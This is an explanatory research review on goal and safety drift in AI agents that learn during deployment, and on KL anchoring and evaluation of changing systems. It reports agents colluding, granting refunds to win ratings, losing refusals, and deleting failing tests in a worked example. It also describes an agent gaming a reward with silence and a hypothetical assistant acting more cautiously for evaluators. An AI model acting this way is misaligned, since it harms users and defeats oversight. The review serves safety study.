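It's also unclear whether dropping the tool was a mistake. A correct answer to a hard problem was meant to earn 5.0, which makes the tool worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. But the paper's sample prompt, for an olympiad-style geometry problem, sets the reward at only 1.2, so the tool would have to add 42 points. If the models' prompts used that figure, the GRPO-trained model's average net reward on hard problems rose from about 0.22 to 0.26 as it stopped using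 the tool.

The prompt told the models to choose whichever strategy maximised expected reward, and they may have pursued that objective throughout. Their judgement of how to achieve it changed, so the experiment is better evidence about competence than about values. The result still matters for safety, because a few examples in the prompt were enough to override a habit that a developer had deliberately trained.

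### Eight agents and a shared record

Han and colleagues also had eight copies of Qwen3-8B play a game in which each agent chose whether to collude. If enough agents colluded, the colluders' capital grew by 20%. If too few did, the colluders lost 20% and the others kept what they had. Every agent then saw what the others had done. When collusion needed four agents to succeed, training against it at first cut the collusion rate from 76.8% to 57.1% with DPO and to 35.7% with GRPO.

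Over three rounds, the rate rose when the threshold was two or four and collusion usually succeeded. It fell, often almost to zero, when the threshold was six or eight and attempts failed. In one run with GRPO-trained agents and a threshold of four, the number of colluders rose from five to seven to eight.

This is better evidence about the effect of success than the tool experiment, because the histories were of similar length and collusion spread only where it had paid off. But joining in may have been a good bet once five others had. In the sample prompt, "collusion" means investing in a shared pool, and a successful investment raises everyone's capital. Nothing in that prompt suggests that investing is wrong, so the agents abandoned a trained preference rather than a moral constraint.

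Trained preferences also persisted in one of the tests Han and colleagues ran. They assigned agents to push a negotiated figure up or down over six rounds. GPT-4.1-mini and the original Qwen model moved the figure the wrong way more often as the rounds went on, but the DPO-trained model rarely did so in any round.

### A refund with a high rating

The closest example of a recent success changing an agent's goals comes from *Your Agent May Misevolve* by Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), later published at ICLR 2026. They simulated a customer-service agent with a memory of past cases for 100 rounds, and gave it ten test requests every ten rounds. Its share of unsafe responses stayed steady until it jumped at round 60. The logs showed that, shortly before the jump, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings.

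One simulated run with ten test requests can't establish the cause. A rerun without that rating would make the case much stronger. The agent's conclusion may also have been correct, since customers like refunds. The error would then be in the rating, as with GPT-4o's sycophancy, and not in recency weighting.

Shao and colleagues tested the pattern more widely with 40 hand-written cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. Each gave a model memories of an action earning good feedback, then a request for which that action was unsuitable. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the memories in more than 60% of cases. In one, a medical agent told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Without the memories, no model gave an unsafe response. Telling the models to treat memories as references rather than rules lowered the average unsafe rate from 71.8%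 to 51.4%.

### Harmless work that weakens refusals

Agents can also become less cautious even when nothing has rewarded carelessness. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let seven models build up experience from harmless web and household tasks, then gave them harmful requests. When the models used a fixed memory of earlier tasks, every model carried out a larger share of the harmful requests (the attack success rate) on every test.

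They then tested whether longer prompts were to blame. They removed the stored experience and lengthened the system instructions by the same amount. The table gives attack success rates for three of the five models in this comparison, which used ReasoningBank instead of a fixed memory:

| Model and test | No experience | With experience | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, web | 37.0% | 51.0% | 38.0% |
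| Claude Sonnet 4.5, web | 17.0% | 22.0% | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, web | 48.0% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o, household | 21.2% | 27.9% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, household | 30.1% | 36.8% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, household | 24.5% | 32.3% | 24.5% |

The content of the memories therefore caused most of the rise. Zhao and colleagues explain that the entries describe how to complete tasks but rarely when to refuse them, which makes the agent more likely to act. Giving the agent more entries at a time made it less safe, although each entry was harmless. This could happen even if the agent gave recent entries no extra weight and overrated nothing. Comparing lessons from harmless tasks that succeeded with lessons from harmless tasks that failed would show whether success matters.

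Part of the rise also reflects agents becoming more capable of harm, but not necessarily more willing to do it. Zhao and colleagues inspected cases that had flipped from safe to unsafe and found that in some, the stored experience had mainly corrected the format of the agent's output. The agent could then complete a task that formatting errors had previously blocked. These cases accounted for 18% to 39% of the flips in the household test, with the highest share for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

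In a more realistic version, the agents also received harmful requests while learning. Memories of refusing these requests largely prevented the rise in unsafe behaviour, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they refused too often. Memories of carrying out harmful requests made behaviour steadily less safe.

Shao and colleagues found a larger effect in a coding agent that ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B. After three rounds of drawing lessons from software repairs, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, and successfully produced such code for 20.6% of requests, up from 0.6%. The instruction to treat memories as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9% and lowered the rate of successfully producing harmful code to 13.1%.

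### Tools, workflows and weights

Shao and colleagues describe four pathways through which an agent can change: memory, tools, workflows and the model itself. They call unintended harmful change through any of these pathways "misevolution".

In the tool tests, agents wrote a program for one task and reused it in a second task with a security risk. Eight models acted unsafely in an average of 65.5% of cases. The researchers also hid malicious code in projects that an agent might want to adopt. The most careful model rejected only 7.3% of these projects, though the rate rose to 69.0% when the prompt asked it to assess their safety. Both results concern security skills, and neither shows an agent getting worse with experience.

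In the workflow test, an optimiser spent 20 rounds rearranging how a system generated code, judging each arrangement by how well it solved ordinary programming problems. The best version wrote three answers and selected one. Its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The selection step tended to favour the more detailed answer, which could also be the more harmful one. Adding a safety reminder to that step only reduced the attack success rate to 77.5%. The language model had not changed, so a system can behave worse even if none of its components has acquired new values.

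Changes to the weights are harder to undo. Shao and colleagues examined models trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. Every model's safety score fell gradually over 200 training steps, although the tasks contained nothing overtly harmful. Extra safety training raised one model's safe-response rate from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Another system, SEAgent, learned to use a computer by practising tasks built around its recent failures. It lost its tendency to refuse harmful instructions and began to click on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

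These are the best examples of a lasting change that reaches new situations, because coding practice changed how models answered unrelated harmful requests. But ordinary forgetting could explain them, since fine-tuning on school mathematics also lowered models' safety scores. Too much success is an unlikely cause, because SEAgent focuses on failures.

### Do agents keep the goals they receive?

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured whether agents keep to a goal stated in their instructions. Four models managed a simulated stock portfolio, with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions. News articles and emails then argued for the other goal. The drift score was the drop in the proportion of money invested according to the assigned goal, compared with a run without this pressure. When the goal was profit and the prompt stated it plainly,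 scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling the models that profit was their "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly, so some of the drift may have come from vague instructions.

In a harder test, agents were told to pursue profit temporarily, as a means to reduce emissions later, and then to switch back. Most models drifted more after a longer profit phase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, buying no unsuitable shares in 240 runs, even after more than 90,000 tokens. When Arike and colleagues combined this test with outside pressure and asked the agents at the end what their goal was, GPT-4o mini usually named something close to the temporary goal. These answers are the most direct sign of a changed goal in these experiments, although the model may only have been describing the behaviour in its context.

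Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. Most of it disappeared when they replaced the profit phase with a single message of equal length that repeated one token. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with meaningless sentences, drift increased with the number of such replies, though few of the correlations were statistically significant. These results suggest that agents continue whatever pattern their own record contains, which could also explain why Han's models stopped using their tool.

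*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with newer models, such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, and found practically no drift over 30 steps of pressure. But several drifted when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted from its goal. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient. After a planned switch of goals, many models put new money into the right shares but didn't sell the wrong ones, which looks more like poor execution than a new goal. In a simulated emergency room, most models recovered fully.

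An agent can have a low drift score without having good values. The emergency-room agents had orders to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, and they could get a perfect score only by resisting pressure to consider who was most seriously ill.

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) found that agents often drift towards what they learned in training. They gave coding agents a rule to follow over 12 requests and planted code comments that argued against it. When told to favour efficiency over security checks, GPT-5 mini complied at first but broke the rule in every run by the ninth request. It rarely drifted from security towards efficiency. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, drifted away from a privacy rule when comments stressed the usefulness of the data. Both agents abandoned an instruction because of arguments in the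 comments, without any run of success.

In both trading studies, agents that drifted then received something like a reward, in the form of messages praising the new direction. The praise was mixed with other pressure, so the results don't show how much it contributed.

### Drift in reported incidents

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 695 real-world failures from two public databases of AI incidents. They classed 56 (8%) as accumulated behavioural drift, meaning that repeated interaction had moved a system away from its intended role or from what the user currently wanted. In 43 of these cases a person took part in each exchange, and in the other 13 the agent worked with more autonomy. The databases contain only publicly reported cases, and Wang and colleagues warn that the counts don't show how common each failure is.

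This broad category includes Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began to produce racist abuse within sixteen hours of its release as it adapted to users' messages. It also includes ChatGPT addressing people by names it had inferred from earlier conversations, even when they had turned memory off. In a third case, a Claude agent ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers talked it into cutting prices to zero, giving away stock and buying a live fish, until the business went broke.

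None of these three incidents began with a run of real success. Tay learned from what hostile users told it, and the vending agent gave in to persuasion while it was losing money. The incidents show that deployed systems drift, but they give little support to the idea that learning from success causes it.

### Three routes to new goals

A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, gives a broader account, describing three ways goals might change.

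One route is that developers lose control over how learning generalises. Before release, they can select training tasks that are unlikely to teach bad habits, but an agent that learns on the job trains on whatever work it receives. A coding agent with impatient users might learn to skip tests. It might also learn more broadly that it can break rules when someone is in a hurry, and apply that lesson when handling payments or personal data. This route resembles the four-step argument, and the safety losses that Shao's and Zhao's teams measured are consistent with it. But it works just as well if the agent gives old and new results equal weight.

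Reflection could also change an agent's values. An agent with open-ended tasks has to think about its subgoals and may come to examine its broader aims, especially when they conflict or the situation is unfamiliar. It could then reinterpret several values as instances of one simple principle, which the post calls value systematisation. For example, an agent that is supposed to be helpful, ask for consent and protect data might decide that all three serve user satisfaction, and stop asking for consent because users find it annoying. If it stores that conclusion, later sessions will start from it. This process doesn't require success, and the experiments on memory and goal drift don't test it.

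Goals could also spread between copies of an agent through a shared memory bank or shared weight updates. The post's particular concern is a value that favours gaining influence, which might spread more effectively than others. In the collusion game, behaviour spread through a shared record, and Menon and colleagues showed models picking up another model's drift from a transcript. Both are examples of imitation, and neither involved a value that promotes its own spread.

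The routes could reinforce one another. An agent might pick up a bad tendency from its work, turn it into a general aim through reflection, and pass it on to other copies. According to the post, all these risks are much more severe when updates can move the agent arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested, and when people can't read the updates.

It also lists three possible benefits of learning during deployment. Memories in plain language give overseers something else to monitor. Continued learning could let developers correct misaligned behaviour faster. An agent that remembers past episodes may also be able to report more accurately on its own conduct. In the refund case, readable records let Shao and colleagues trace the change to a particular interaction.

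### How lasting the changes are

There are good reasons to doubt that the agents in these studies acquired new values. Most of the tests were short simulations, with at most five easy problems in Han's tool experiment and 12 requests in Saebo's. Many used small or older models. Arike and colleagues acknowledge that their environment was already too simple in 2025 to measure drift reliably in the strongest models.

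Many of the changes are also reversible. In Shao's 40 cases, models without the memories behaved safely every time. In Zhao's experiment, attack success stayed close to its original level when longer instructions replaced experience. This suggests that the stored experience affected the agents' behavior without changing their underlying values. But an operator has to notice the problem before clearing the memory, and clearing it also discards useful lessons. Changes made by retraining are harder to undo because they are mixed in with everything else the weights encode.

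Longer simulations suggest that sudden failure may be as much of a problem as gradual drift. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model fell into a loop of errors in some runs and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly related to how full the context window was.

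A group's mix of values can also change when its individual members are mostly stable. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), language models played people with assigned values in a simulated society. When GPT-4o played the characters, only 1.9% moved away from the position they had taken in their first two conversations, by the stricter of two measures. Yet the population's final mix of values differed from the assigned mix, and some combinations that were rare at the start became more common.

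## How well does anchoring to an earlier checkpoint work?

Anchoring can keep a retrained model close to the version its developer tested if the anchor stays fixed and the penalty for moving away is strong. The penalty also limits useful changes, so some developers weaken it, let the anchor move, or drop it. Most of the experiments concern models that exploit a faulty reward or forget old skills. They cover changes in behaviour but don't test whether an anchor stops an agent from overrating its recent successes or changing its goals. Anchoring the weights also doesn't limit drift in a memory bank.

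### How the penalty works

If π₀ is the anchor and r(y) is the reward for an output y, training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here E[r(y)] is the average reward of outputs drawn from π. The developer chooses β, a positive number that sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the anchor.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a device that keeps the probabilities summing to 1. At the best policy, a small change in any π(y) brings no gain, so

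r(y) − β · ( ln( π(y)/π₀(y) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

Each output's new probability is its probability under the anchor, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward and then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose the coding agent can respond to a failing test by fixing the bug or by deleting the test, which its developer forbids. The released version deletes the test 1% of the time, so the odds of deletion start at 1 to 99. Deleting the test earns 1 more unit of reward than fixing the bug, because users like the speed and don't notice the deletion. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7, and the deletion rate rises to 2.7%. With β = 0.2, training multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 148, and the rate rises to 60%.

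We can check the second figure against the objective. A rate of 60% gives an average reward of 0.6 units. Its KL divergence from the anchor is 2.09, so at β = 0.2 the penalty is 0.42 and the objective is 0.18. The objective would be 0.08 if the agent always took the shortcut, and 0.01 if it stayed at 1%.

The anchor protects best against behaviour that the released version almost never shows. If the agent had deleted one test in a million, the same reward at β = 0.2 would raise the rate only to about 0.015%. An action with zero probability stays at zero. But the anchor also limits useful behaviour, so at β = 1 a useful action that starts at 1% and earns 1 extra unit of reward reaches only 2.7%.

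### Small steps that add up

A developer who retrains repeatedly has to choose an anchor each time. It could be the released version every time, or it could be the version from the previous round. The table follows the shortcut under both choices, with β = 1 and the same reward in every round:

| Round | Shortcut rate, fixed anchor | Shortcut rate, moving anchor | KL from previous round, moving anchor | KL from release, moving anchor |
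|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 2.7% | 6.9% | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 16.9% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 2.7% | 35.5% | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 2.7% | 60.0% | 0.12 | 2.09 |

Five rounds at β = 1, each anchored to the one before, end at the same 60% as a single round at β = 0.2. In general, k rounds at β end where one round at β/k would. A moving anchor therefore slows drift but doesn't limit how far it can go. A developer who compared each version only with its predecessor would never see a divergence above 0.12. At Cursor's pace of up to one new version every five hours, five rounds would take about a day.

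*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the solution as a Bayesian update, with the anchor as the prior belief and e^(r/β) in place of the evidence. In the example, each round brings the same one-unit advantage, so a moving anchor counts the same evidence five times. Starting from the latest belief would be right if each round brought new evidence.

A fixed anchor also limits the effect of chance errors better than a moving one does. Suppose the shortcut has no real advantage, but each round's feedback randomly makes it look 1 unit better or 1 unit worse. With a fixed anchor and β = 1, only the latest error matters, so the shortcut rate is always either 2.7% or 0.4%. With a moving anchor, the errors add up. After 25 rounds they typically total about 5 units in either direction, which would bring the rate to 60% or almost to zero.

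If each round of training reaches the best policy, that policy depends only on the anchor and the latest feedback. Anchoring therefore discards real lessons from earlier rounds along with the errors, unless the developer keeps older feedback in the training data.

### Why developers let the anchor move

A fixed anchor can bring training to a halt. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, explains that training on problems with checkable answers stalls after a few hundred steps because the penalty for diverging from the anchor grows until it dominates the objective. ProRL, a method from 2025, periodically replaces the anchor with a recent copy of the policy and resets the optimiser. The penalty falls to zero at each replacement, so the model can keep improving, but it can also keep drifting, as in the table's moving-anchor columns.

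*WARP* (Ramé, Ferret et al., 2024) measured the trade-off by training Gemma 7B, a Google language model, to earn high scores from a reward model (a network that predicts people's preferences). With no penalty, the score rose fast, but the KL divergence reached 200 within about 1,000 steps, and the paper attributes most of the gain to exploiting the reward model. With a fixed anchor and β = 0.1, the score levelled off at about −0.62. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.01, it reached −0.46.

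Replacing the fixed anchor with a moving average of the policy's own weights gave higher scores for the same divergence from the starting model, except at low divergence, where the fixed anchor with β = 0.01 scored equally well.

The moving average works like the constant-step update, but averages model weights instead of rewards. In most of the WARP experiments, each step moved the anchor 1% of the way toward the current weights. At this rate, the released version's weights make up 37% of the anchor after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500.

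WARP also merges several models trained separately from the same start, then moves the merged model part of the way back to that start. The changes that two runs make to the weights are nearly perpendicular, so a plain average of them would be about 71% as long as each one. WARP instead uses spherical interpolation, which restores the full length and gave higher rewards than plain averaging at a slightly higher divergence. The runs differed only in the order of their prompts, so merging them might cancel some effects of data order, including recency, but Ramé and colleagues did not test this.

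WARP's return step usually kept 30% of the model's change from its starting point, and the result became the starting point for the next cycle. In side-by-side comparisons with Mixtral 8x7B, scored from −1.5 to 1.5, the model averaged 0.07 with the moving anchor alone, 0.13 after one full WARP cycle and 0.18 after three, with no further gain after that. It also beat Google's own Gemma 7B 1.1 on six standard tests, scoring 66.8 against 55.6 on school mathematics, for example. These results measure quality and skill, not whether the model kept to rules it had learned earlier.

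Another option is to reset the model instead of the anchor. One method keeps a running average of the model's weights, periodically resets the model to that average, and then restarts the average from the original weights. In language-model experiments, it achieved higher reward with less drift in the same number of steps.

The shortcut example shows why it matters which version a model returns to. The table assumes β = 1 and that moving the weights part of the way back moves the logarithm of the odds by the same fraction, which is only roughly true of real networks:

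| Arrangement | Shortcut rate after 5 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor stays at the release | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Anchor moves to the latest version | 60% | over 99.9% |
| Anchor moves, and each round keeps 30% of its own change | 4.3% | 80% |
| Anchor moves, and each round ends halfway back to the release | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Moving the model part of the way back to its release checkpoint makes the drift level off, because the correction grows as the model gets further from that checkpoint. The drift only slows if the model is instead moved part of the way back to where it was at the start of the previous round.

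### Penalties on important weights

A developer can also anchor the weights directly. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to each weight according to its importance for an old task. While the network learns a new task B, it minimises

L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

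Here L_B is the error on the new task, θᵢ is a weight, θ*ᵢ is its value after training on the old task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ, the weight's Fisher information, measures how strongly the network's outputs on the old task respond to small changes in that weight. The penalty therefore most strongly resists changes to the weights that matter most for the old task.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on handwritten digits, making each new task by shuffling the pixels in a fixed way. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalising changes to every weight equally reduced the forgetting but kept the network from learning new tasks properly. With EWC, it learned new tasks well and still remembered the earlier ones. They then trained an agent on ten Atari games in turn, scoring human-level play on each game as 1 point. Without EWC, the total stayed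 below 1 out of 10, whereas with EWC the agent learned several games. Both agents had a separate replay buffer for each game and a module for recognising which game they were playing. A replication with the same title by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) confirmed on two benchmarks of digit images that EWC greatly reduces forgetting and slightly slows new learning.

EWC estimates the importance of each weight separately, which can give poor results. In the earlier two-weight example of forgetting, only the sum of the weights matters for the old task, so weights of 0 and 1 would solve both tasks. But EWC penalises changes to both weights equally, even if their sum stays the same. With λ = 1 and half the squared error as the loss, it moves the first weight from 0.5 to 0.25 and leaves the second at 0.5, so the output is wrong by 0.25 on both tasks.

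### Current practice

KL penalties remain common but are no longer universal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 text, explains that training on human preferences typically includes a penalty for diverging from a reference policy, often the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Implementations spread the penalty over an answer's tokens and usually give the reward at the end. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the same objective is used for answers that can be checked, and that practical algorithms only approximate it. The figures in the shortcut example therefore show the direction and rough size of the effect, not what a particular training run would produce.

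Moving anchors are also an accepted option. *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes the reference as either fixed or a moving average. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) update the reference while training on stored preference data, as a remedy for models that drift too far and get worse.

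The penalty is most disputed for reasoning models. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, includes a penalty that anchors the policy to the base model, but some researchers now drop it because they consider it too conservative for long chains of reasoning. Methods without the penalty rely on other stabilisers, such as clipping, which limits how much an update can gain by changing an output's probability. Clipping compares the new policy with the recent one that produced the data, so it too limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can eventually move from the base model.

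Dropping the penalty is easier to justify when a program checks the answers than when users supply the reward. Users may reward flattery or fail to notice a deleted test, and without an anchor, nothing in training would stop the model at 60%.

### Rare outputs with enormous rewards

A small KL divergence doesn't always mean that a faulty reward has had little effect. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the measured reward as the true value plus an error, and shows that the outcome depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of ever larger errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

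Suppose the anchor's outputs earn more than t units with probability 1/t³, which is a heavy tail. A new policy makes such outputs more common, so that they occur with probability 1/t. This adds about 1.5 units to the average reward for any large t, while the divergence shrinks as t grows. With a light tail, where the original probability is e^(−t), the same change adds about 1 unit and the divergence stays near 1:

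| Threshold t | KL with a heavy tail | KL with a light tail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 1.00 |

Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors in the measured reward are heavy-tailed, some policies that barely diverge from the anchor earn an arbitrarily high measured reward but are no more useful than the anchor. They don't prove that training would find such policies. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to a policy's true value, that value grows without limit as the penalty is weakened, provided it has no upper bound of its own.

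A test for heavy tails used two open reward models to score tens of thousands of token sequences, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. A search for high-scoring sequences found one so improbable that using it 1% of the time would increase KL divergence by 13 units and the average reward by less than 0.03. The search did not cover the whole space of outputs, so worse cases could exist.

Light-tailed errors may not be enough if the errors depend on an answer's true quality. Suppose a reward model judges excellent and terrible answers perfectly but is very noisy on middling ones. The highest scores then go mostly to middling answers whose errors happened to raise their scores, and selecting more strongly for high scores brings true quality back to average. This resembles maximisation bias, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that this dependence between error and quality explains why real models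 get worse under heavy optimisation.

The heavy-tail problem could affect an agent that earns a share of revenue or trading profit, but not a coding agent that earns 1 for a kept edit and 0 for an undone one, because the coding agent's reward can't exceed 1. Capping revenue or profit rewards would remove the extreme values, but Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to take huge losses into account.

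### Anchors that only imitate people

An agent that stays close to its anchor may still do things that the people the anchor imitates would never do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies anchors that learned to predict what trusted people do. Suppose those people never delete a failing test, but the anchor is uncertain about this and gives deletion a probability of 1%. An agent that matches the anchor exactly, and so deletes 1% of failing tests, has zero divergence from the anchor but infinite divergence from the people.

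The gap is largest for simple behaviour in new situations. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal predictor that gives every computable pattern some probability, and gives more to patterns that a shorter program can describe. Suppose "behave normally until something unprecedented happens, then pursue maximum reward" takes 20 more bits to describe than normal behaviour. The predictor then gives that pattern at least about a millionth of the weight it gives to normal behaviour. An agent that switches to this strategy adds at most about 14 nats to its total KL divergence from the predictor, however long it continues. More training data hardly helps, because some simple event is almost always still unprecedented.

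No real system is such a predictor, so they also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. They limited the agent's KL divergence from the base model to 10 or 20 units over the whole conversation. With a limit of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and once silence had become the pattern, continuing it added almost nothing to the KL divergence. With a limit of 10, the agent did this only part of the time.

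GPT-3.5 Turbo, acting as judge, rated the base model's teaching better than the 20-unit agent's in 89% of comparisons and better than the 10-unit agent's in 85%. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversation but kept the total divergence limit the same, the share of empty replies stayed about the same or rose, even though divergence per token fell. Developers should therefore track total divergence, which is hard to control in a loop that resets the limit every round.

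Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious anchor. For each action, it uses the lowest probability given by any of several plausible models of the trusted people. If three models put the shortcut at 1%, 0.1% and zero, the anchor gives it zero, and an agent with a finite divergence from the anchor will never take it. The probabilities then sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. Cohen and colleagues prove that if one of the plausible models describes the trusted people correctly, the agent is at least as close to those people as it is to the anchor. Nobody yet knows how to compute this anchor efficiently for a large model.

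### Anchors that are flawed or out of date

Anchoring preserves the released version's faults as well as its strengths. If that version skips the tests on 30% of edits, and skipping them doesn't affect the reward, the best policy under the anchor still skips them 30% of the time. Anchoring would also tend to preserve any overconfidence the model had at release. The leading models that Kaddour and colleagues tested were badly overconfident before any learning in deployment.

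The same pull also slows useful changes when the agent's work changes. Suppose a calendar service renames a field, as in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, and the released agent uses the new name only 1% of the time. If the new name earns 1 extra unit of reward, a penalty with β = 1 lets its use rise only to 2.7%. Lowering β to about 0.15 would raise that to 90%, but it would also raise use of the forbidden shortcut to 90%, because the shortcut has the same starting rate and the same reward advantage. No single value of β can allow the new name and prevent the shortcut, so the developer has to correct the reward or replace the anchor with a newer version that people have checked.

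The penalty also applies only to the prompts in the training data. An agent that trains on bug reports is not penalized for changes in how it handles email. The developer can add email prompts to the penalty, but must first foresee that they matter. Holding outputs close to an anchor also does not repair a network that has lost the ability to learn, because the damaged weights stay in place.

### When the drift is in memory

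An agent's policy depends on its memory as well as its weights. For a task x, the change that memory causes is

KL( π(· | x, m) ‖ π(· | x, m₀) )

where m is the current memory and m₀ is the memory at release. This can be large even if the weights never change. In the 40 cases that Shao and colleagues wrote, no model responded unsafely until it received the memories, so an anchor on the weights would have shown no drift at all.

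Memory needs its own equivalents of an earlier checkpoint. An operator can give the agent a protected core of instructions that it can read but not rewrite, restore a snapshot (a dated copy of the memory bank), or reset the agent by clearing its memory and starting again from the original instructions. However, protecting an instruction from edits doesn't ensure that the agent follows it. Xu's agents almost never acted on a system-prompt instruction by the time it mattered. Restoring a snapshot discards good lessons along with bad ones, and because errors can spread to later lessons, the snapshot must date from before the first mistake.

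The most specific figure for anchoring without retraining comes from a simulation in *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026). The paper proposes "adaptive behavioral anchoring", which adds examples of an agent's early behaviour to its prompt, and more of them as the agent drifts further, and reports that this reduces drift by 70.4%. Rath modelled 847 workflows and scored their stability from 0 to 1 on 12 measures, using each workflow's first 20 interactions as the baseline. Over 200 interactions, the average score fell from 0.94 to 0.67 in 50 workflows without any remedy, and from 0.93 to 0.86 in 50 with anchoring. The 70.4% is the difference between the two final scores (0.19) divided by the fall in the workflows without a remedy (0.27).

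That figure depends on how Rath modelled drift, so it can't show how much anchoring would help a deployed agent. The score also partly measures consistency with earlier behaviour, so examples of that behaviour would be expected to improve it even if the agent's work got no better. Rath also reported reductions of 51.9% from summarising old interactions and 63.0% from sending work to stable agents while resetting drifting ones. Combining both with anchoring gave a reduction of 81.5%.

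Other work already relies on the simulation. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, cite its rate of decline under the heading "Anchoring to observed data", although their text does mention that Rath simulated the workflows. They propose keeping the anchor outside the agent, where a separate program compares the agent's recent tool calls and transaction results with a reference record, again using KL divergence. The program can block an action whether the drift came from weights or from memory. Its automatic controls can tighten limits or stop the agent but never loosen a limit, so that an attacker can't gradually get the rules relaxed. This also means that a limit tightened after a legitimate change in the work would stay tight until a person intervened. Marín and Chaudhary work through two attacks on paper and leave measuring the system's performance to later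 work.

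## How can a system that keeps changing be tested and approved?

Developers can test an agent that keeps learning by repeating the release tests as it changes, comparing each version with the released one, and keeping the ability to restore an earlier version. The tests and comparisons can reveal drift, but they can't guarantee how the agent will behave after further learning. EU law and US guidance both allow the maker of a learning system to have some changes assessed in advance, but the US guidance covers only medical devices, and the EU requirements for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027.

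### How test results go out of date

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates the problem with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Before release, evaluators confirm that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default. These results hold until the next version if CodeBot's weights stay frozen, but if the weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions, the results soon apply only to a version that is no longer in use.

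CodeBot might learn attack techniques from security researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons. It might also refuse less often. If 95 out of 100 users who object to a refusal have a good reason, training on user satisfaction would favour giving in to objections, which also helps the five who don't. CodeBot could even learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that evaluators ask and answer them more cautiously, which would make new tests misleading too.

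These scenarios are hypothetical, but Shao and colleagues measured a similar loss of refusals in a coding agent that learned from software repairs. That agent changed through its memory, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative treats as a separate and easier problem. An operator can delete a harmful document from memory, but nobody can reliably remove a single harmful pattern from a model's weights. Release tests go out of date whether an agent's memory or its weights change.

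### Testing the path an agent takes

In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues propose that evaluators study how an agent's behaviour changes as it gains experience. They describe its behaviour at any moment by a profile of its capabilities (what it can do) and propensities (what it tends to do, such as refusing harmful requests or answering honestly). The profile leaves out the particular facts, tools and permissions an agent has, so two agents with the same profile can pose different risks if, for example, only one has stored a password.

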